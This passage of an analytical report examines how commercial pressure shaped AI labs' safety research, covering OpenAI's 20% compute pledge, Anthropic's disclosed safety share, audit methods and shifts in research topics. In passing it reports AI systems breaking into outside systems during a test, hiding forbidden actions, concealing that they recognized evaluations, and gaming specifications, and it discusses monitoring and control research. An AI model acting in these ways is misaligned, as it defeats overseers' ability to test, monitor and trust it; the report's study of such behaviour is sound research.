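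Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, took part in the board's failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The team then had nobody influential enough to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, commercial pressure is not the only possible cause, because the team had also lost a power struggle.

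According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources said, but some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. It is also unclear from the summary whether the 1% to 2% is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of all the compute it was using by then.

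### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) sent to Altman that July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, so it never had to give a percentage.

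In its reply, OpenAI also described the promise differently. It said it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a "multi-year period", and had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman then posted that the promise was for at least 20% of computing resources to go to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

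OpenAI was partly right about the original wording, since in its 2023 announcement it did expect many teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment and treated safety work on current models as additional. By August 2024, the promise covered all safety efforts. This was a large change, because a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with a scam is a safety effort but has little to do with controlling a superintelligence.

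Later court testimony did not settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He was judging the team's value, not how much compute it received. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as reported in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict doesn't settle the question either, because the case was not about the pledge.

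### What 20% could mean

People read the pledge differently from the start. The South China Morning Post described it in 2023 as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", a wording that could include future deliveries. The senators wrote of 20% of the company's computing resources and did not mention 2023. One of Kahn's sources said even the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

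A hypothetical lab shows how much the share of compute going to safety depends on how the promise is read. When the lab makes the promise, it has secured chips that can do 100 units of computing a year. It uses all 100 units in the first year, and its yearly compute then triples each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows what share of each year's compute would go to safety if the lab kept its promise in full.

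| What the lab means by 20% | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the original stock in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| The same total, with most of it in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20% of the original stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of all compute every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

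The largest total is 40 times the smallest. In the first row, the lab gives safety 5 units of compute every year, exactly as it promised, but safety's share falls from 5% to about 0.2%. The 5 units would probably also cover fewer safety tests each year, because each test has to run the model, and larger models usually take more compute to run.

The tripling is hypothetical, but OpenAI's compute has certainly grown fast. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The world's total was also growing, so OpenAI's compute must have grown even faster. A promise based on the compute it had in 2023 would now cover only a small part of what it uses.

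The different readings also make it harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise. If it meant to spread 20% of the 2023 stock evenly over four years, it would have had to provide only about 4% of that stock by the time it dissolved the team. The team could have received that share without ever getting "anything close to 20%." The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would be well short of that schedule if it refers to the same stock, but it would fit a plan to provide most of the compute in the last year, which ends in July 2027.

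The team almost certainly got much less computing power than an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise without knowing how much other teams used for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the size of its 2023 stock of computing power and the amount it has used for alignment so far.

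### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic never promised a share of its compute to safety, but it has disclosed an estimate of the share used. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two figures may overlap because AI agents can also do safety research.

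The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. If research and development took half of the company's total, safety's share of all its compute would be 3%. Research and development may still be the better denominator, just as it makes sense to leave salespeople out of a comparison of research staff. But the 6% is not comparable with a figure for a whole company, such as the senators' version of OpenAI's 20%.

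The figure also covers only one week. If a lab gives safety 6 of its 100 units of research computing power and then finishes a training run that was using 40, safety's share will rise to 10% the following week without any extra safety experiments. A pause in training for safety reasons would have the same effect. Anthropic has not published an equivalent figure for an earlier year, so the 6% can't show whether safety's share rose or fell as the company grew.

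Anthropic also warned against using the figure to measure its overall safety effort, arguing that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article. The argument is plausible, though convenient for a company with a low percentage. A researcher can spend weeks designing a test that takes an hour to run. But the Superalignment team's complaints show that the argument doesn't hold for all safety research. A lab that gives its safety researchers few chips will also tend to get research that needs little compute.

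Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data and have them monitor figures like these. If it does, keeps its definitions the same and also reports its total compute, the 6% could become the first point in a useful series showing both the amount of compute used for safety and its share of the total. Google DeepMind appears not to have published a comparable figure.

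### What a checkable pledge would state

Outsiders can check a lab's compute pledge only if the lab states the total that the pledged share is measured against, the period it covers, which hardware and work count toward it, and who will audit it.

The denominator could be the compute that a lab owns, uses or has under contract, and these can differ a lot. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what each lab uses, and notes that this differs from what it owns because some labs mainly rent from cloud companies. "Secured" could cover rented chips, or even chips not yet delivered. The lab would also have to publish the total, or outsiders couldn't calculate 20% of it. The period needs a schedule as well as an end date, or the lab can put off nearly all of the work until the final year.

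Hardware matters because chips differ in speed. If a lab has 50 old chips and 50 new ones that each do three times as much work, and it gives its safety team 20 old chips, the team has 20% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power. A pledge should therefore be measured by work done, or at least give newer chips more weight. If the New Yorker's report about the oldest hardware is right, a plain count of chips would have overstated what the Superalignment team received.

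The definition of eligible work may be the easiest part to stretch. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, though the two are easy to confuse. It applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, and the added compute goes to a safeguard, not to research.

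If monitoring counted, though, a lab could quickly fulfill a promise based on an old stock of chips. The invented lab promised safety at least 20 units over four years. In the fourth year, when it uses 2,700 units, it could use all 20 to monitor 100 units of its other work, less than 4% of that year's compute. It would then have kept its promise without running any alignment experiments. OpenAI's 2024 wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", would allow this. The original wording, about solving superintelligence alignment, makes it much harder to justify.

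*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an audit could work. It is designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, but much of the method could also be used to verify a safety pledge. Each company would log all its computing jobs in a database, recording each job's chip hours, chip type, user and kind of work. It would then adjust for chip speed, separate capabilities research from everything else, and publish the totals.

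Dean and Larsen think this basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around them. That would be accurate enough to detect the change in their example, in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But if the error means six percentage points, it is as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported. Checking a safety pledge would also require counting safety research separately, because other work uses compute too. In the same example, the company that slows down uses 51% of its compute to serve customers, which counts as neither capabilities nor safety research.

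### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger share, calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This amount would rise as a lab's budget grew, unlike a promise based on the 2023 stock of computing power.

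The target is a share of spending, so it can't be compared directly with a share of compute. A lab might spend 80% of its research budget on compute and 20% on staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute and a quarter of the staff, it receives just under 10% of the budget (0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 25%). Even if every researcher worked on safety, the lab would still have to give safety about 17% of its compute to reach a third. For a lab that spends most of its budget on compute, meeting the target therefore depends largely on how much compute safety gets.

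A large target also gives labs a reason to relabel existing work as safety. "Safety and ethical use" is broad enough to cover much of what makes a chatbot reliable, so a lab that counted generously could get much of the way to a third without changing its work. The table compares the proposal with the two versions of OpenAI's promise.

| What a checkable pledge states | OpenAI, July 2023 | OpenAI's reply to senators, August 2024 | Bengio and colleagues' proposal |
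| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023, amount not given | Compute it "had secured", amount not given | AI research and development budget |
| Period | Four years, no schedule | "Multi-year" | No end date |
| Hardware | Not stated | Not stated | Does not apply to money |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | Safety across the company | Safety and ethical use |
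| Auditor | None | None | None |

OpenAI's promise became harder to check between 2023 and 2024 because the company became vaguer about the period it covered and the work that counted toward it. The voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies made to the White House in July 2023 are even harder to check. They included a promise to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society but didn't specify an amount of compute or money.

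### Money for outside researchers

Some of the largest sums associated with AI safety are for work outside the labs. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning practical protections against the risks of AI. It did not say how much each would get or by when. Resilience could include alignment research, but also defenses for hospitals and power grids that have little to do with how a lab trains its models.

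OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research led by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is much less than the foundation's $25 billion, but its purpose is far clearer. It would cover the salaries of 15 to 21 people for one year at the $350,000 to $500,000 that Anthropic pays its research residents. If 1% of the $25 billion went to alignment research, that would be $250 million, or 33 times the Alignment Project commitment. Without a breakdown, the $25 billion total is almost no use for measuring spending on safety research.

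The foundation may also be less independent of the company than an ordinary donor. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring. The newer of the other two is Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. The overlap is a reason to look at who receives the foundation's grants, though it doesn't prove that the foundation will avoid funding research that embarrasses the company.

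An analyst should record outside grants separately from research inside the lab, even though grants can pay for valuable work and the recipients may be freer than a lab's own staff to publish bad news. If a lab cuts its safety budget by $50 million and gives $60 million to universities, total safety spending rises by $10 million while safety research at the lab shrinks. Commercialization could cause both changes, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares.

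Anthropic separates its giving from its safety research more clearly. In October 2026 it announced a public benefit fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The company said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety research would stay in-house because the research has both public benefit and "for-profit value". The fund could pay for such things as donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It could therefore become very large without paying for any safety research.

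## Which kinds of safety research gained and which lost?

Commercialization could change which kinds of safety research a lab does without changing the total, if some of that research has "for-profit value", as Anthropic put it when it decided to keep such research in-house. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers a year before it has a product, 8 on training and testing chatbots and 12 on longer-term problems that no customer has yet. Some years later it still publishes 20, but 16 are on chatbots and 4 are on longer-term problems. A count of safety papers would show no change, although the number on longer-term problems has fallen by two-thirds.

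A shift like this would be better evidence of commercial incentives than a change in the total. Revenue can raise the total while launch deadlines lower it, and the two effects may cancel out. A growing company also tends to do more research on every topic, whereas commercial incentives should favor research that improves a product or satisfies a regulator over research that does neither. But the mix of topics also changes when researchers drop methods that fail or take up new problems because models start behaving in new ways.

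### Topics and incentives, 2022 to mid-2024

Delaney and colleagues put each of the 80 papers in their sample into the category that fitted it best. They then made tentative predictions about the next few years, based on the reputational, regulatory and practical gains that each kind of research offers a company.

| Kind of research | Papers | Share | What a company gains | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
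| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | Helpful chatbots that rarely offend | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Help with hiring, explainability rules and model design | No large fall |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Access to higher-stakes uses | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Evidence for regulators and the public | No large fall |
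| Power-seeking (whether models try to gain resources or influence) | 3 | 4% | Little so far, and limits could make AI agents less useful | Growth if models start to do it |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | More reliable answers | Growth if the methods work |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Very little in the near term | Little growth |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Easier compliance with privacy law | Some growth |
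| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Almost nothing, and some legal risk | Little growth, except perhaps at Anthropic |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Agents that cooperate well, but nobody clear to blame when they don't | Little growth |
| Control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) | 0 | 0% | Wider use of models that might be misaligned | Growth if outsiders show that it works |

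The first four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. All four have commercial uses, but interpretability has the least direct ones, since few customers would notice it. Delaney and colleagues thought it might attract talented engineers and help a company obey rules that require it to explain a model's decisions. They also saw a reason for companies to avoid it, because progress might encourage governments to write such rules. At least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than incentives do.

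Labs have much worse incentives to study model organisms, which are test models deliberately made misaligned. Publishing such work may alarm the public and give lawmakers a reason to regulate. If a lab's products later fail in the same way, a court may be more likely to find it negligent because the lab already knew about the problem. The test models are also simpler than a lab's best models, so studying them does little to improve its products.

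These shares cover two and a half years as one block, so they don't show a trend. The zeros also understate what the labs did. DeepMind researchers had helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but the search missed this and similar work, partly because the titles lacked the search keywords.

### How the predictions did

Research on model organisms is the most interesting test because labs had so little incentive to do it. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that after they trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice in narrow areas such as car maintenance, it also misbehaved on unrelated topics. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described an experiment on whether the company's pre-release audits could catch models that its researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of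 LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published that May, tested a new auditing method on a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned.

That makes three pieces of work in twelve months. The previous study counted one paper in two and a half years, though the two counts follow different rules. Anthropic's contributions don't contradict the forecast, because Delaney and colleagues expected that Anthropic might continue this research despite its incentives. OpenAI's contribution is harder to reconcile with the forecast.

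The incentives to build model organisms may have changed. A lab that tells customers and regulators that its audits work needs to test them, and a model with a known flaw is ideal for this. The sabotage experiment checked an audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a product. Labs that use model organisms this way have the same commercial incentives to build them as to run safety evaluations, and those incentives were strong all along.

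The forecast for power-seeking was more accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest once models were capable enough to misbehave in this way. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page featured a report on unintended actions by Claude, both in tests and in the company's own use, and an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. The match is rough, since a model can do something unintended without trying to gain power. OpenAI's monitoring of its riskiest internal work fits the prediction that control research would grow, though a count of papers might miss it. Research on evaluations shows no sign of decline. Within two months, Anthropic released Bloom, a tool for automated tests of behavior, and a new version of Petri, a similar tool, with 70 more test scenarios.

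Several of the predictions are hard to prove wrong because they applied only if technical results were promising. The incentives can also explain opposite outcomes, since a lab might publish evaluations to reassure regulators or not publish them because it fears that its models will fail.

Putting each paper in one category causes a further problem, as the work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows. Their method trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes a snapshot of the model's internal numbers in words, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training aims to bring the rebuilt numbers close to the originals, which is possible only if the description carries real information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

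This is interpretability research, but it also concerns evaluations and honesty, and part of it uses a model organism. Under the single-category rule, it would probably count only as interpretability and add nothing to the 1% for model organisms. Delaney and colleagues published their list of papers and their code, so another researcher could sort the papers from 2025 and 2026 into the same categories. Ideally, the new count would allow several categories per paper and re-sort the older papers in the same way.

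### Research on products in use

Strauss and colleagues concluded that company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while companies' attention to bias had declined. By their account, only academics were still giving attention to ethics and bias by 2025.

The size of these shifts is much less clear. The yearly figures appear only in a chart, and the text describes a "notable acceleration" in alignment and testing but doesn't quantify it. The yearly counts for each topic must be fairly small. After adjustment for shared authorship, the five companies had 255 safety papers over five and a quarter years, which is about 49 a year across eight topics, or roughly six per topic each year. If papers on bias fell from eight one year to four the next, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 40% of the time.

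Some research on bias may also have changed category. An OpenAI model assigned each paper a single topic, so it could have classified a paper on training a chatbot to be less biased as alignment. Strauss and colleagues observed that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be addressed before release. They also found that several papers on flattery and persuasion were classified under alignment and other topics.

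They considered their results broadly in line with those of Delaney and colleagues, but that earlier study didn't cover products in use, so it can't confirm a move away from them.

The study's best-known result is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, compared with 6% of university papers. Both are shares of all papers on generative AI, not just safety papers. Strauss and colleagues identified the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician", "financial" and "misinformation".

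| Area | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behavior, including persuasion and flattery | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
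| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the entire gap. Without them, the figures are about 3.5% for companies and 3.2% for universities. Several of the universities have medical schools, so their lead in medicine may have little to do with commercial pressure on the labs. The misinformation gap is harder to attribute to something other than commercial pressure.

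Accuracy made up twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. Commercial incentives could explain this, because a chatbot that makes things up is a worse product. But the two groups devoted nearly equal shares to whether AI products manipulate people, a topic that commercial incentives would lead companies to avoid. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

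Universities may instead have neglected these subjects because outside researchers can rarely see the companies' records of what users say to chatbots. A low university share therefore doesn't mean that a subject is unimportant, or that companies would have ignored it without commercial pressure.

Anthropic has done more research on deployed products since the data ended in March 2025. Its *Societal Impacts* page lists a 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 users described what they wanted and feared from AI, and research on how independently AI agents act in practice. By May 2026 the team had 30 posts, compared with 50 from alignment and 35 from interpretability, according to Anthropic. It is therefore hard to describe such research as absent there, although asking users about their hopes isn't the same as looking for harm.

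### Two interpretability teams change course

The clearest recent change of topic was within interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how models work by breaking them into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now put more weight on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift had taken place over the previous year.

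Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses these tools to help monitor its models at work, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

The models had also changed. People often check a model by reading its written reasoning, which fails if the model reasons internally. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and cited a similar warning from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents, a natural question for interpretability researchers.

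Basic research continued. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson were still analyzing a single-layer model to learn which of its internal connections matter (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The team also kept a program on the basic science of how models think and generalize.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where the team could make measurable progress.

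In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda blamed the old methods. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can hopefully name. For half of that year it mainly tried to improve scores for how well the pieces reproduced the original activity, and Nanda didn't think he had learned much from that work. When the team tried practical tasks instead, the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler tools were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

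Nanda also described a success that didn't require detailed understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but only because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, and took the difference. Subtracting it made the model stop treating the test as a test, so they could measure its behavior again. According to Nanda, nobody could have done this a year earlier, because the models weren't capable enough to show the problem.

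These changes could noticeably affect a future count. If Anthropic had published 4 interpretability papers instead of 12 in the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, and the other 8 had been on monitoring and testing, interpretability's share would have been 14% instead of 24%, and evaluations would have risen from 11% to 21%. An analyst could conclude that the labs had given up on understanding their models, when one team had moved to related problems.

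### Commercial pressure or better reasons?

Anthropic's shift may have had a commercial motive, since it came in the same year that the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Interpretability also has commercial value. Amodei has argued that companies don't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior. Better monitoring would help Anthropic sell to those companies.

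But so would a complete explanation of how Claude works, perhaps even more. This motive explains why a company would fund interpretability, but not why it would move from the ambitious kind to the practical kind. Impatience would explain that shift better, because investors may not want to wait many years for results. However, people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years also have a reason to prefer research that produces results in 18 months, even if they don't care about revenue.

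The evidence for the scientific explanation is fairly specific. Simple tools beat sparse autoencoders at particular tasks, and less of newer models' reasoning is visible. Researchers have an obvious reason to describe their decisions as scientific, but Nanda admits that months of his team's work had taught it little, which makes his account more believable. The agreement between the two teams is weaker support than it seems, because both belong to companies that sell AI models and the same commercial pressure could have pushed them in the same direction.

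Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disagrees that the ambitious approach failed. He thinks researchers misread early evidence when they concluded that neural networks pack unrelated concepts together almost arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames much of the apparent mess on weak tools and the design of an old image model. With ordinary improvements to that design, he found that at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. He presents his view as a working hypothesis, but if it holds for the largest language models, the two labs may have cut back on reverse-engineering too early.

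The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Evidently, a company under commercial pressure can still want ambitious interpretability research if it looks likely to succeed. So in this field, difficult methods and fast progress explain the shift better than commercial pressure does, though that pressure may have made the teams less patient.

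Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation for the change in research on bias and products in use, but it is less certain that this change happened. Besides commerce, Strauss and colleagues point to a belief among researchers that the gravest danger comes from the model itself, in rare but catastrophic scenarios. A lab whose staff hold that belief might neglect bias in hiring even without commercial pressure.

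Research on addiction and emotional dependence could help separate these explanations, because its findings could hurt sales and it can be done with existing methods. Anthropic has begun to give outside researchers data on how people use Claude. If outsiders start using such data to publish on dependence while the labs, which have far more of it, publish nothing, the most likely reason would be commercial pressure.

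## Can DeepMind before 2022 or the nonprofit OpenAI serve as a baseline?

To show that commercial pressure changed a lab's safety research, an analyst needs a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what the lab would have done without that pressure. The obvious periods to base it on are OpenAI's years as a pure nonprofit, from 2015 to early 2019, and DeepMind's years before 2022, when it had no chatbot to sell. Both labs did well-known safety research in those periods, but with very few people and with AI systems very different from today's.

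### What the labs worked on before they had products

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI's safety work picked up pace in 2016, the same year as a landmark paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues). The paper uses a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. The other problems are supervising a system when people can't check everything it does, letting it explore without causing damage, and preparing it for situations unlike its training.

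"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, of whom three worked at Google Brain, two at universities and only one, John Schulman, at OpenAI. Counting by first author would credit the whole paper to Google, while fractional counting would credit a sixth of it to OpenAI. Several of the others, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, later joined OpenAI, so it is easy to give the lab too much credit for the paper.

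"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had authors at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so it belongs to both baselines. A count that credits each paper to every lab with an author on it would include this one twice.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. No language model of the time could argue well enough to test this, so they used pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one trying to convince it of the right digit and the other of a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate.

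DeepMind's safety team also worked with toy problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight small games in which a program moves around a grid. In one, the program must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The visible reward depends on getting there quickly, but a hidden score also penalizes pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. The team tried two standard learning algorithms, and neither handled the games satisfactorily.

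The team also studied specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward but not what its designers wanted. By 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

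### How many people and papers

At the end of 2016, DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time technical safety researchers, most of them newly hired, and OpenAI had 0.5 to 1.5. These estimates come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) and are based on anecdotal hiring information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had the largest group in the field, with seven research fellows.

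DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2017 that the company had about 700 employees, according to Business Insider. Four people would be about 0.6% of that number. But DeepMind also set up an ethics research group that year, which was expected to grow to 25 people, IBTimes UK reported. Including the ethics group would make DeepMind's early baseline several times larger.

The next estimates are from 2022. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked in technical AI safety. He first estimated five each at DeepMind and OpenAI, then raised both figures to ten. That year, an OpenAI employee counted about 30 people there working on alignment, 100 on capabilities and 15 on policy. The employee's alignment count is three times McAleese's revised estimate, so any outside estimate for these years needs a wide margin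 of error.

In 2024, a member of DeepMind's safety staff put its alignment and frontier safety teams at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries, after growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% so far that year. These figures imply roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, well above the outside estimate of ten, though the definitions may differ.

Riedel and Deibel compiled a database of about 360 works from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations with a significant focus on safety, including OpenAI and DeepMind. The database includes papers from the proposed baseline period, but they decided against charting individual organizations over time because the number of technical safety papers fell in 2020 and they couldn't explain why.

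Some of the missing papers had probably not reached the organizations' websites yet. The pandemic may have slowed research, or researchers may have switched to blog posts, which the main count leaves out. But the database moves a preprint to a later year when a journal or conference publishes it, which should have raised the 2020 count relative to earlier years. The number of papers on forecasting and governance also didn't fall.

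OpenAI launched its first product, a paid API, in the middle of 2020, and it published fewer safety papers that year. Riedel and Deibel saw the same drop at DeepMind and at two university groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. None of the three had launched anything similar, so the API may not explain OpenAI's drop.

DeepMind's baseline also depends on what the database includes as safety research. A reader commenting on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the project's announcement, complained that the database included much of DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) but omitted similar work from elsewhere. A stricter definition would lower the baseline and make any later growth look larger.

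### What the accounts show

Both labs had to file accounts. The table combines OpenAI's nonprofit tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, with the UK accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited.

| Year | OpenAI nonprofit, all expenses | DeepMind, staff and related costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $11.2 million | £105 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | about £200 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | £398 million |
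| 2019 | $3.3 million | £468 million |
| 2020 | $13.0 million | £473 million |
| 2021 | $1.4 million | £969 million |
| 2022 | $1.3 million | £595 million |

None of these figures separates safety from other work, so at best they can serve as the denominator for calculating safety's share. AI Impacts assumed that an industry researcher cost $300,000 a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 0.5 to 1.5 safety researchers would have cost $150,000 to $450,000 for a full year, or between 1% and 4% of its 2016 expenses. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million that year, or 17% of its expenses.

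OpenAI's nonprofit filings are a measure of the lab only through 2018. The nonprofit's expenses fell 94% in 2019 because the lab moved most of its staff to the new capped-profit company. Schulman, for example, earned about $542,000 from the nonprofit in 2018, then $217,000 from it and $250,000 from related organizations in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses rose in 2020, but OpenAI's *Form 990* lists $10.3 million of that year's expenses as grants, so the rise doesn't reflect a revival of research there.

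DeepMind's figures cover more years but are no easier to interpret. Its staff costs more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, while its workforce grew from about 700 to the roughly 1,000 reported in The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. Analytics India Magazine puts these costs at £473 million for 2020, almost the same as in 2019, yet takes this as a sign of active hiring.

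Costs then doubled in 2021 and fell by 39% in 2022. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) attributes the fall to lower staff costs, including stock-based pay. Other Alphabet companies formally employ DeepMind's staff and charge DeepMind for them, so a change in pay or in these internal charges can look like a change in the number of researchers.

### The nonprofit OpenAI as a baseline

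One reason to use the nonprofit OpenAI as a baseline is that it was not commercial. Its 2016 application for tax-exempt status said it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or ...", as quoted in AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

But this version of OpenAI was running out of money. It took in $50.0 million in 2018, spent $51.5 million, and ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at that rate of spending. Its donors had committed $1 billion in 2015, but its filings show contributions of only $97 million from 2016 to 2018.

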